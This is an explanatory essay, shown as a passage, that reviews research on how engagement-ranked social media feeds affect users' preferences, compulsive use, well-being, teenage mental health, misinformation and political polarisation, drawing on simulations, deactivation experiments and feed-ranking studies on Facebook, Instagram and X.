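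In a simulated news site, showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article visited less often. The simulation was designed to test whether the training method affected how much readers' interests drifted. It is not evidence that real readers' interests drift, because both effects were built into it.

In one version, a simple recommender learned from each click. In the other, 20 recommenders learned in parallel, and every ten steps the program replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The second method produced accurate predictions sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. Each recommender was still learning only to predict the next click, but selection favoured those whose earlier choices had made readers more predictable.

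A/B tests that run for weeks could select recommenders that change users' tastes in the same way, even if no engineer intends it. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent the effect by moving recommenders between separate groups of simulated readers, so that no recommender would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in their simplest tests but not on the simulated news site.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users who gradually adopted tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy. A system trained to maximise engagement over a whole series of recommendations scored 7.49, while one that considered only the next choice scored 5.71. The first system scored higher by pushing users towards tastes that were easier to serve. When the researchers valued the same recommendations by the users'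 original tastes, the first system scored −0.08 and the second 1.99.

The researchers then penalised the far-sighted system for moving users away from their original tastes, or from the tastes they would have developed on a feed of random posts. Its score by original tastes rose to 6.21, but engagement fell by about 30%, to 5.28. The researchers describe this loss as slight, but it leaves the system less engaging than the short-sighted one, so a company that sells advertising would have little commercial reason to add the penalty.

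It is also unclear which changes of taste deserve a penalty. Someone who discovers jazz through a feed may be glad their taste changed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would want a system that tried to keep people's preferences from changing. They also designed their simulation to reward manipulation, and wrote that nobody had yet measured how often it happens in practice.

### Evidence from working platforms

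*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a field experiment in which a large short-video platform tried to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to get some rest. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% among the users who received the boost, and their overall use rose by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

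Luo and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm's learning. It had shown some users too few celebrity videos to learn that they liked them. The campaign provided that evidence, and the algorithm then recommended more celebrity content. On this account, users' tastes stayed the same while the algorithm's estimate of them changed. The algorithm also treated interest in a bedtime reminder as a reason to show more videos, which shows how badly engagement can serve a goal such as sleep.

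*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a feed can change people. In 2023 the researchers randomly assigned active American users of X, nearly 5,000 according to Bocconi University, to the ranked feed or a newest-first feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the ranked feed engaged more, and some of their political opinions shifted. They also began to follow conservative activist accounts that the algorithm had shown them, and kept following them after the algorithm was switched off.

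This is a lasting change in what people choose to see, and it makes newest-first order harder to treat as a neutral baseline, because Milli's participants may have found the accounts they followed through earlier recommendations. But the experiment on X doesn't show that the algorithm moved people towards tastes that were easier to satisfy, which is what Krueger and Carroll feared. It also found no detectable change in self-reported party allegiance, though that may take longer than seven weeks to change.

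### Clicks as protest

People also change their behaviour because they know that an algorithm tracks it. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, and 32 said they had deliberately engaged with posts, or avoided doing so, to influence what other people saw. Some people join organised campaigns, such as those in which TikTok readers have boosted books by marginalised authors whom they believe the algorithm suppresses.

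Fedorova and colleagues model a platform that infers tastes from similar users but has limited data, so it detects only the strongest patterns. Suppose the mainstream pattern has a strength of 10, a niche pattern has a strength of 3, and the platform misses anything below 4. It will recommend popular items to everyone, including the people who would prefer niche ones. If enough mainstream users pretend to like a niche item, they can raise the niche pattern above 4, and the platform will start recommending niche items to the people who like them. If mainstream users pretend too much, the platform will wrongly infer that they prefer niche items too.

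When the protesters' campaign against the algorithm works, some users get better recommendations and nobody gets worse ones. The platform also gains if it measures success by total engagement, because the protesters' insincere clicks add to the total. In this case, engagement and welfare rise together even though many of the clicks don't reflect what people like.

The researchers also tested the idea on records from Goodreads, where people log and review books. They altered the records of 80% of the readers with mainstream tastes so that these readers appeared to support ten niche books and their authors. A recommender trained on the altered records made much better recommendations for the targeted niche readers and lost very little accuracy overall. Few real campaigns could recruit such a large share of mainstream readers, so the test is stronger evidence that the mechanism can work than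 that it works in protests of ordinary size.

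## Compulsive use and other costs to users

Someone who spends three hours a day on TikTok may enjoy all three, so time spent is a poor measure of harm. Economists look instead for use that people regret or would have ruled out in advance. They define addiction as a combination of *habit formation*, which means that using something today increases a person's demand for it later, and a *self-control problem*, which means that people use more than they would have chosen beforehand.

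Habit formation can be harmless. Someone who practises the piano may come to want to play more, and is usually glad of it. A habit does more damage when the person also has trouble with self-control, because one evening of unwanted scrolling makes another more likely.

Researchers can detect self-control problems by offering people ways to restrict their own phone use. People who always stop when they mean to don't need a lock on their phone, so those who set one without any reward, or give up money for one, presumably expect to scroll for longer than they would like. Kleinberg and colleagues modelled this as a conflict between an impulsive self and a reflective self, and experiments can measure it.

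### How much use people would rather avoid

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults who had Android phones. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To test for habit formation, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. This group used the apps 56 minutes less per day, a drop of 39%. Cutting down also made it easier to keep using less after the payments stopped. The group used the apps 19 minutes less per day than the control group in the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

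To test for self-control problems, the researchers let a randomly chosen group set a daily time limit for each app. New limits took effect the next day, so people had to decide in advance, and most could not immediately override them. Nobody was paid to set a limit, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

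The researchers then estimated how much people would use the apps if they had no self-control problems. The limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, but lower use would also weaken people's habits, which would reduce use further. Using a model that includes this effect, the researchers estimated that use would fall by 48 minutes a day, or 31%. More than half of that reduction comes from the model, which assumes, for example, that habits fade at a steady rate. The 22 minutes were measured directly, but surveys had guided participants through choosing their limits, and a limit feature buried in a settings menu would probably reduce use by less.

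Participants also varied widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

Participants mostly knew about their weakness. The control group underestimated its future use by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, so Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that people foresee their own behaviour is roughly right. But participants did little to act on this knowledge. People who learned three weeks ahead that they would be paid to cut down could have made it easier by starting early. They cut down early by only about 12% as much as the model predicts for someone who takes their own habits fully into account.

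A company that sells advertising earns as much from an unwanted minute of use as from any other. If the 31% applied equally to every app in the experiment, a platform that helped all its users stop when they wanted to would lose nearly a third of the time it has to show them adverts.

Allcott and colleagues value the loss to users at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across 254 million Americans. They also cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users. On these figures, people can overuse a platform and still be better off with it. But the figures depend on what each person would need to be paid to give up the platform while everyone else kept using it.

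Psychologists are warier of the word "addiction". The American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders lists gambling disorder but no social media equivalent. The clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), thinks the word may suit a small number of people who can't stop even though their use seriously impairs their lives, but is wrong for the vast majority. Her view is compatible with the phone-limit results, since someone can scroll for 48 minutes more than they would like and still hold down a job. The wording matters partly because of lawsuits such as the one in which a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in March 2026.

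### Paying people to leave

Another way to measure how a platform affects its users is to pay a random group to stop using it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues did this with Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They randomly assigned 2,897 people, recruited through adverts shown to 1.9 million.

Participants who left Facebook spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. They knew less about the news, but their well-being rose by a small 0.09 standard deviations. After the experiment ended, they used Facebook less and valued it less. Even so, the World Happiness Report (2026) points out that people who had just had a happier month without Facebook still wanted a significant sum to stay off it for another.

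In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) report a much larger experiment, run before the 2020 presidential election. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who each spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered 27% of these users $150 to stay off it for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for the first week only, so the comparison measures the effect of five additional weeks.

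At the end of the study, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks. Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. Either change would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The Facebook effect is about 22% as large as the average effect of psychological treatments such as mindfulness training, and the Instagram effect is about 15% as large. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested.

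Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram had a larger effect, 0.111 standard deviations. This fits a common worry about Instagram, but the researchers had not planned the comparison, and checking enough subgroups will usually turn up one that stands out by chance.

Participants spent most of the time they saved on other apps. People who left Facebook used it 37 minutes less per day but reduced their total app use by only about 9 minutes. People who left Instagram replaced all of the time with other apps, including TikTok and YouTube. The experiment therefore measures how much worse Instagram is than the apps people used instead. If Instagram and those apps are about equally bad for people's mood, leaving one would have little effect even if together they did considerable harm.

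Reason (2025) saw little evidence in the results that social media hurts its users, and noted that eight of the 27 authors were Meta researchers. Under their agreement with Meta, the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. Selection is a bigger concern than Meta's involvement, because Meta invited 10.6 million people to the Facebook experiment and fewer than 1% completed it. Meta has also run an internal deactivation study, which is of interest mainly for how the company responded.

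### The collective trap

In all these experiments, the people who left had friends who stayed. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American college students how much they would value everyone leaving at once.

In a survey in the summer of 2023, 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, all university students, made a series of choices between money and access to their accounts. These choices showed the smallest payment for which each student would deactivate their account for four weeks. A computer would then generate an offer for a randomly chosen student at each university, who would receive it only if it was higher than their minimum. Overstating their minimum could not raise the payment and might lose the student an offer they would have accepted.

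The researchers asked each student about three situations. In the first, only the student would leave. In the second, the researchers would already have offered to pay all the other participating students at the university to leave. In the third, the student would decide whether all the participating students at the university, including the student, left together.

| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
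|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Leaving after others have been asked to leave | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The usual way to value a free product is to ask what people would need to be paid to give it up. By that measure, TikTok is worth $55 a month to the average student who uses it, but these students would on average be happier if none of them had it.

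Bursztyn and colleagues explain this by separating two comparisons. Let u(1, X) be a person's well-being when they use the platform and a share X of other people do too, and u(0, X) their well-being when they stay off it. Then

value of staying on = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

value of the platform existing = u(1, X) − u(0, 0)

Economists usually assume that people who don't use a product are unaffected by those who do, so a non-user's utility is the same whether other people use the product, u(0, X), or nobody does, u(0, 0). If staying off becomes more unpleasant as other people join, u(0, X) is lower than u(0, 0).

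The average TikTok user would pay $24 to live in a world without TikTok. But a user who left while everyone else stayed would be $55 worse off than if they had stayed too, and $79 worse off than in a world without TikTok. Users therefore stay, even though they would prefer that TikTok didn't exist. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*.

The trap weakens the argument that a platform must benefit people because they keep using it. Their continued use shows only that staying is better for them than leaving while others stay. Everyone in the model has self-control and judges accurately, so even a disciplined person could be caught. In practice, the trap and compulsive use probably reinforce each other, since someone who scrolls more than they mean to also gives their friends more reason to stay.

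The exact amounts may be off. The researchers promised to deactivate accounts campus-wide only if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students, and students in the Instagram survey put the chance of this at about 45%. Students who thought it more likely were willing to pay more, so disbelief may have made the trap look smaller than it is. Many users also refused to take part in any deactivation, including 54% in the Instagram survey. Of those who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed.

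The students' answers might have reflected a dislike of technology companies or of other people's phone habits. To check, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps. Students placed a high positive value on these even when everyone would lose them together, and only 5% wanted a world without them, so the method probably doesn't produce negative values by itself. The comparison does less to rule out disapproval of social media in particular, because few people object to their friends using map apps.

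The study's results also conflict on which app traps more of its users. More TikTok users than Instagram users would pay for everyone to leave, but when the researchers asked users whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users said yes, against 57% of Instagram users. The safer conclusion is that a large share of student users feel trapped on both.

### Harm to people who stay off

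Students who didn't use TikTok disliked it even more. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 83% of them would pay something for a campus-wide deactivation. Including them raises the average amount students would pay from $24 to $43. Given the sample sizes, the non-users alone must have been willing to pay somewhat more than $60 on average. The Instagram figures are much less reliable because almost everyone used Instagram, leaving only 25 non-users in the sample.

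People who don't use a platform probably miss jokes, plans and gossip. Among users who wished the platform didn't exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

This harm is an unusual external cost because it can bring the company more customers. Someone who feels left out because all their friends are on Instagram may well open an account, whereas people downstream of a polluting factory don't respond by buying its products. The returned share of this harm may therefore be negative. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can increase demand by making it worse to stay away, and give the examples of TikTok hiding comments and X hiding full threads from people without an account.

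The trap also makes it harder for users to punish a company for making its product worse. The earlier example of a profitable harmful change assumed that users could easily leave. If quitting TikTok while others stay costs the average student $55, a change could make the app almost $55 worse for that student before quitting became the better choice.

### The dispute over teenagers

Depression, self-harm and suicide have become more common among American teenagers since about 2012. Life satisfaction among 15-year-olds fell significantly between 2015 and 2018 in 40 of the 47 countries and territories with data from PISA, an international survey of school students. Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to social media.

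Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, make the case for a causal effect and describe themselves as arguing for the prosecution. They separate the question of whether social media is reasonably safe for adolescents today from the question of whether its spread caused much of the decline in the 2010s.

Part of Haidt and Rausch's case on safety concerns direct harms such as cyberbullying and sexual extortion. In an internal Instagram survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. Haidt and Rausch know of no researcher who denies that millions of adolescents suffer such harms every year. The scientific dispute is mostly about whether heavy use also makes young people depressed and anxious.

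In a 2024 Pew survey, 25% of teenage girls said social media harmed their mental health, but 74% of teenagers said it made them feel more connected to their friends' lives. These are self-reports, and people are not always right about what causes their moods.

Correlational studies compare the mental health of heavier and lighter users. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, among others, found only small associations. It is also hard to tell cause from effect in such studies, because a lonely teenager may turn to Instagram for company. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard correlational methods to their 2020 election data, the results differed from their experimental results in no consistent direction. The true effect could therefore be larger than a small correlation suggests, or there could be no effect.

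Critics of the causal account, such as the psychologist Candice Odgers, also point to the small effects in experiments. If social media had caused most of the decline, they argue, quitting should help much more than it does.

Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, replies that these experiments measure the effect of quitting after years of use, whereas the theory is about joining at an impressionable age. They also last weeks instead of years. Most importantly, they take one person off social media while everyone around that person stays on it. A girl who quits Instagram for a month still goes to a school where students socialize through it, and she may feel lonelier than before. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) makes a similar argument and recommends assigning whole networks of friends to leave together,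 a method platforms already use in their own product tests.

The collective-trap study supports Felton's distinction, because students wanted to be paid to leave alone but offered to pay if everyone would leave. Felton's argument removes an objection to the claim that mass adoption harmed a generation, but it doesn't show that the claim is true. If short experiments on individuals can't refute the claim, they can't confirm it either.

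Natural experiments, in which some event changes a whole group's access, come closer to testing that claim. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin found that college students' mental health worsened when Facebook became available at their colleges in 2004 and 2005. Entire campuses joined at about the same time, so this result includes the effects of other people's use. But it concerns only college students and a much simpler website than today's Facebook. Allcott and colleagues cite several recent studies in which restricting phones at school improved pupils' well-being, academic performance or both. Those restrictions also removed games, messages and other distractions on phones, so the gains may have little to do with social media.

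A small average is also compatible with serious harm to a few people. If leaving Facebook improved the mood of 6% of users by a full standard deviation and no one else's, the average improvement would be 0.06 standard deviations, as in the 2020 experiment. This would fit Nesi's view that a small group has a severe problem. But in that experiment, the effect did not differ significantly between people who started out in a better or worse emotional state, so if such a group exists, low mood at the start doesn't identify it.

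Some of the disagreement is about how much proof to demand. Haidt and Rausch require only that harm be more likely than not, because they think children would lose little by having to wait until 16 to use social media. Techdirt's editor, Mike Masnick, thinks broad restrictions would hurt the many young people whom social media helps. News coverage tends to leave out these distinctions. In January 2026, a Guardian headline about a study said that time on social media doesn't increase teenagers' mental health problems. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* objected that much of the discussion exaggerated the study's findings.

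The experiments are good evidence that an adult who quits one platform for a few weeks will usually feel only slightly better, but they don't show much about a 13-year-old whose whole class is online. Social media plausibly contributed to the decline in teenagers' mental health, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

### How much of the harm comes from ranking?

Deactivating an account removes friends' photos, comments and strangers' messages along with the ranked feed, and limiting phone use restricts all of these together. Experiments that do either can't show whether people would be better off if they kept the app but saw its posts in a different order.

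Some harms occur without ranking. Facebook had no News Feed when it reached the colleges that Braghieri and colleagues studied, so a ranked feed can't have caused the decline in students' mental health. The fear of missing a party invitation would also exist on a service that shows the newest posts first.

Comparisons between platforms give mixed hints about whether ranking harms users. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers embrace complexity in social media and teen mental health* describes a study in which TikTok and YouTube, where recommendations choose much of what people watch, had worse associations with well-being than Snapchat and WhatsApp, which people use mainly to message friends. That pattern is consistent with ranking being harmful, but the study was descriptive, and the apps differ in many other ways. When Haidt and Rausch surveyed Americans aged 18 to 27 with the Harris Poll, 47%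 wished TikTok had never been invented, but only 15% said the same of YouTube, which also ranks by predicted engagement.

Ranking could plausibly make things worse for vulnerable people. In *Addressing the "Cursed Equilibrium" of Social Media Algorithms*, Rand and Hendrix (2025) interview Cristiana Firullo, a doctoral student at Cornell. While struggling with an eating disorder, she noticed that Instagram kept showing her posts about food and exercise. She argues that the software can't distinguish obsession from enjoyment, so it responds to obsessive viewing with more of the same. Each recipe or workout video may be harmless, leaving moderators no reason to remove it, but hundreds in a row may do harm. This would be a clear delegation error, but it is so far a hypothesis based partly on her own experience.

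The closest experimental evidence is Milli and colleagues' comparison of Twitter's ranked and newest-first feeds. But it measured reactions to individual tweets, not whether ranking makes people scroll longer than they want to.

A better test would combine the methods of these experiments. Researchers could give some people a ranked feed and others a newest-first feed for several months, and let both groups set time limits. If ranking worsens self-control problems, people with the ranked feed should set stricter limits and give up more money to keep them. The researchers would have to switch whole groups of friends at once to also capture the effects of the collective trap.

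## Effects on misinformation, hostility and political opinion

Someone who argues with a stranger's post about immigration may enjoy the argument, but the reply helps spread the post to other people, some of whom may end up misinformed or angrier at the other side.

Ranking by engagement creates a feedback loop in which reactions raise a post's rank, more people see it, and some of them react too. Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, measured the effect of rank in Reddit's largest politics community, where people share and discuss news articles. The study used Reddit's published code to recreate the scores that ordered the posts, then compared posts that narrowly outranked another post with posts that were narrowly outranked. Moving from second place to first raised the number of comments on a post by 43.6%.

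A post with an early lead can therefore keep it without being any better than the others. The same loop occurs on X and Facebook, because their predictions use early reactions. Posts that provoke people should gain most from it. Milli and colleagues found angrier political tweets in Twitter's ranked feed, which fits this explanation but doesn't show that readers became more hostile or worse informed.

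### A model of popularity ranking

*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, Journal of Public Economics, 2026) models the loop mathematically. The model concerns a question whose true answer is a point on a line, such as how much good a vaccine does. People's opinions form a bell curve around the truth, and so do the positions of the available news articles.

Before clicking, people can see only which side an article takes. Most prefer their own side, and everyone is more likely to click on an article near the top. After reading an article, they like or share it only if its position is close to their own.

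The crucial assumption is that people with extreme views are more likely to like and share. In the simplest version of the formula, someone whose opinion is d standard deviations from the centre is willing to do so with probability

1 − e^(−d²/2)

This comes to about 12% at half a standard deviation, 39% at one and 86% at two. There are more moderates, but they react so rarely that most likes and shares go to articles some distance from the centre.

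The platform gives each click a weight of 1 and each like or share an extra weight, η. If a fraction μ of an article's readers like or share it, its popularity before any effect of ranking is proportional to

1 + η × μ

Suppose that 2 in 100 readers like a moderate article and 12 in 100 like a more partisan one. If the platform counts only clicks, each article scores 100 points per 100 readers. If each like adds 10 points (η = 10), the moderate article scores 120 and the partisan one 220. If each like adds 100 points (η = 100), the scores are 300 and 1,300. The partisan article moves up the feed, where people of all opinions are more likely to click on it, and it collects more likes.

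Engagement rises because the feed leads people to articles that attract more likes and shares. Germano and colleagues measure misinformation as the average distance between the truth and the articles people click on, and polarisation as the gap between what the two sides click on. In their simulation, raising η from 0 to 100 increased misinformation from 2.4 to 3.6 and polarisation from 1.8 to 2.8. People also saw more extreme articles from the other side, which could make their opponents seem more extreme than they are.

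These effects can occur without anyone intending to mislead people, but they depend on who likes and shares. If moderates and extremists were equally active, a higher η would draw attention towards the truth, and both misinformation and polarisation would fall. Germano and colleagues cite data on more than 10 million American Facebook users, in which people at the political extremes shared a disproportionate amount of the political and world news, but not of the sport and entertainment news. The same formula might therefore work well for film recommendations but badly for politics.

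The model also places the truth in the middle of public opinion, so it treats extreme articles as inaccurate. This simplification is reasonable for some questions, but on others most people are wrong. Germano and colleagues acknowledge that their results may change when the truth lies far from the point that divides the two sides.

Personalisation adds to the polarisation. In an extended version of the model, each side gets its own ranking, which gives less weight to the other side's reactions. People then see and click on more articles from their own side, and engagement rises. This happens even if moderates and extremists are equally active. Misinformation barely changes, because a left-wing reader who would have clicked on a right-wing article now clicks on a left-wing one that is about as far from the truth.

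### Taxing likes and shares

Germano and colleagues propose an *engagement tax*, which charges the platform a fixed amount, τ, for every like or share. The platform then maximises

clicks + likes and shares − τ × likes and shares

A higher η produces more likes and shares, so the tax reduces the company's gain from raising it, which is G in the earlier rule for when a harmful change is profitable. Likes and shares are easy to count, so a regulator would not have to decide which posts are false or tell engineers how to write the algorithm.

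In Germano and colleagues' model, each person clicks on exactly one article, so total clicks are fixed and only likes and shares can change. If a like is worth one cent to the platform, a tax of half a cent still leaves a profit on every extra like, so the platform keeps η as high as it can. Once the tax exceeds one cent, the platform stops rewarding likes altogether. Its preferred η therefore drops all at once, although Germano and colleagues describe it as falling as the tax rises. A real platform would probably respond more gradually, since ranking also affects how often people visit.

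The tax would apply to likes on holiday photos as well as shares of political rumours. Germano and colleagues suggest charging more for political or health posts, but someone would then have to classify the posts, which a flat tax avoids. They also warn that a platform might respond by personalising its feed more. It could also rank by viewing time, which would keep people scrolling without generating taxable engagement.

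### Surveys around Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook began giving more weight to shares, comments and other reactions, a change it called "Meaningful Social Interactions". In the model, this is a rise in η. Germano and colleagues used opinion surveys to look for effects of the change, comparing how the views of more exposed and less exposed people shifted.

Their Italian data cover 26,558 interviews from June 2017 to June 2018. Before the change, 36% of respondents placed themselves outside the moderate centre. Afterwards, that share rose by 4.6 percentage points more among people who used the internet to form political opinions than among others. The difference became statistically significant in the third month. Affective polarisation, which is warmth towards one's own party combined with dislike of others, also rose more among the internet users. The increase was about 0.12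 standard deviations according to the figures in their results, although their text gives 0.9, apparently by mistake.

The survey did not ask about Facebook use, so internet use is a rough substitute for it, though nearly 80% of Italian internet users were on the platform. Italy held a general election in March 2018. The results hold when the researchers leave out interviews from January to March, but the later interviews took place in the election's aftermath.

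The American surveys, from the Pew Research Center, identify which respondents use Facebook. Across 11,234 responses between 2016 and 2019, the share calling themselves very liberal or very conservative rose by 4 to 7 percentage points more among Facebook users than among users of other social media, depending on the statistical controls. The average before the 2018 change was 19%. With only six survey waves in three and a half years, other causes are hard to rule out, so the surveys are consistent with the model but not strong evidence that the change caused the shift.

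### The 2020 election studies

Experiments can provide stronger evidence of causation. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran several on Facebook and Instagram. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess et al., 2023) describes one in which researchers moved a sample of consenting users from the ranked feed to a newest-first feed for about three months.

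Users with the newest-first feed spent substantially less time on both platforms, so the ranked feed was better at holding attention. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. The newest-first feed showed more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, which complicates the case against ranking. On Facebook, however, it showed less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and politically mixed sources.

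One related experiment removed reshared posts, and another reduced content from like-minded sources. Neither changed political attitudes, as Andy Guess discusses in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*. Removing reshares did reduce time on Facebook and clicks on partisan news. The 2020 studies therefore show that ranking and resharing held people's attention, which Meta can sell to advertisers, but they don't show that either made people's politics more extreme.

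### Experiments on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed one kind of content instead of the whole feed in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025). They recruited American users of X during the summer of the 2024 presidential campaign, and 1,256 completed the study. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which flagged political posts that showed at least four of eight signs of hostility or anti-democratic attitudes, such as support for political violence.

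After three days of ordinary use, the extension re-ranked the feed for a week. One experiment, with 727 people, moved flagged posts far down the treated group's feeds, which reduced exposure to them by 91%. The other, with 529 people, added flagged posts and raised exposure by 23%. Control groups in both experiments kept their normal feeds.

People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than the control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of change in American partisan feeling, but both estimates are imprecise, and the true effects could be close to zero. In surveys inside the feed, anger and sadness also changed by roughly 4 to 5 points out of 100, but these changes had faded by the final survey. Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows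 tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows how long the change in feelings towards the other party lasts.

This is good evidence that hostile posts cause some harm, but much weaker evidence that they make money for X. In the 2024 version of the paper, neither experiment significantly changed time on X, likes or reposts. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people whose feeds had fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. The 2024 version also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones.

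Gauthier and colleagues tested X's algorithm in the summer of 2023, when 76% of their participants were already using the ranked feed and 24% had chosen the newest-first feed. Switching the algorithm on for the newest-first users raised their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations to the right. For example, 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on newest-first. Their dislike of the other party did not change. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no significant effect on their opinions.

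The worry is that a company's choice of algorithm can move opinions at all. A move to the right or the left is not in itself a harm. The algorithm also reduced the share of posts from news organisations by 58% and raised the share from political activists by 27%. This might leave people less well informed, but the experiment did not test that. The experiment also cannot show that conservative posts caused the extra engagement, because the ranked feed contained about a fifth more entertainment too.

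### Why the results differ

| Study | Platform and period | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 election | Ranked to newest-first | About 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, summer 2023 | Ranked to newest-first | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, summer 2023 | Newest-first to ranked | 7 weeks | Opinions on issues moved right |
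| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 campaign | Fewer or more hostile posts | 1 week | Feelings towards the other party changed |

The length of the experiments doesn't explain why their results differ, because the shortest found an effect and the longest found none. Three months may still be too short for changes that build up slowly. Election timing doesn't explain the difference either. Guess and Piccardi both ran experiments during presidential campaigns and got different results, while Gauthier found effects more than a year before an election.

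X is unusually political, but switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on attitudes there or on Meta's platforms, so the direction of the switch may matter more than the platform. One reason may be that people who switched X's algorithm on began following new accounts, whose posts also appear in a newest-first feed. By the end, the newest-first feeds of people who had switched contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not. Guess's participants may likewise have kept following accounts they had found through Facebook's recommendations.

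People who choose a newest-first feed may also respond differently to what they see. Gauthier and colleagues found the same asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, but they could not rule out differences in personality. An experiment that switched the algorithm on for new Facebook users would better test whether the asymmetry holds there.

The results probably also depend on what the researchers changed. Facebook's newest-first feed showed people more untrustworthy content but less incivility, and the effects of these two changes could partly cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only people's exposure to hostile posts, so they had a better chance of detecting an effect on hostility.

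Meta also had emergency measures in place against false and inflammatory posts around the 2020 election. Guess and colleagues may therefore have compared newest-first order with an unusually mild ranked feed, which could help explain why the ranked feed contained less untrustworthy content. Gauthier and colleagues warn that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without telling the researchers. But Facebook's emergency measures can't explain why switching off X's algorithm three years later also had no effect.

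These experiments, like those that paid people to leave Facebook, changed things only for the participants. Someone with a newest-first feed still read posts by people who were writing for a ranked one. If a whole platform changed its ranking, politicians and journalists might write differently. The 2018 Facebook change did affect everyone, and Germano and colleagues think this may be why their surveys show effects that did not appear in the 2020 experiments. That is plausible, but the surveys are much weaker evidence of cause than the experiments. It remains unclear how large the effect of a platform-wide change would be.

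### Whose news gets worse

An average can also hide opposite effects on different people. Moehring used Reddit users' comments to estimate how likely each user was to comment on articles from publishers with different political leanings and credibility ratings. Moehring then used a model to predict what would happen if Reddit gave each user the feed that would draw the most comments from them.

Under that feed, people who normally commented on articles from credible publishers continued to do so, while people who often commented on articles from less credible publishers saw and discussed even more such articles. Engagement ranking therefore widened the gap in news quality between the two groups. The second group's comments also became more negative.

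Moehring then changed the objective. A feed that promoted engagement with credible publishers as much as possible reduced total engagement by 5%. A compromise reduced it by only 2% and raised the average user's share of engagement with credible publishers by 6.8 percentage points. Giving everyone the same engagement-maximising feed also reduced engagement by about 2% but barely improved quality. Personalisation can therefore help improve people's news if the company's objective includes quality.

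These are predictions about comments in one community, not the results of a live test, but they suggest that low-credibility news is profitable at the margin. If advertising revenue fell by the same 2%, a company with Meta's recent sales would lose about $1.3 billion a quarter.

### When hostile content also earns money

The most direct evidence that harmful content earns platforms money comes from an experiment that counted adverts. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people in 2022, mostly through Twitter adverts. Participants installed a desktop browser extension that worked on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After a two-week baseline, the extension hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group for six weeks.

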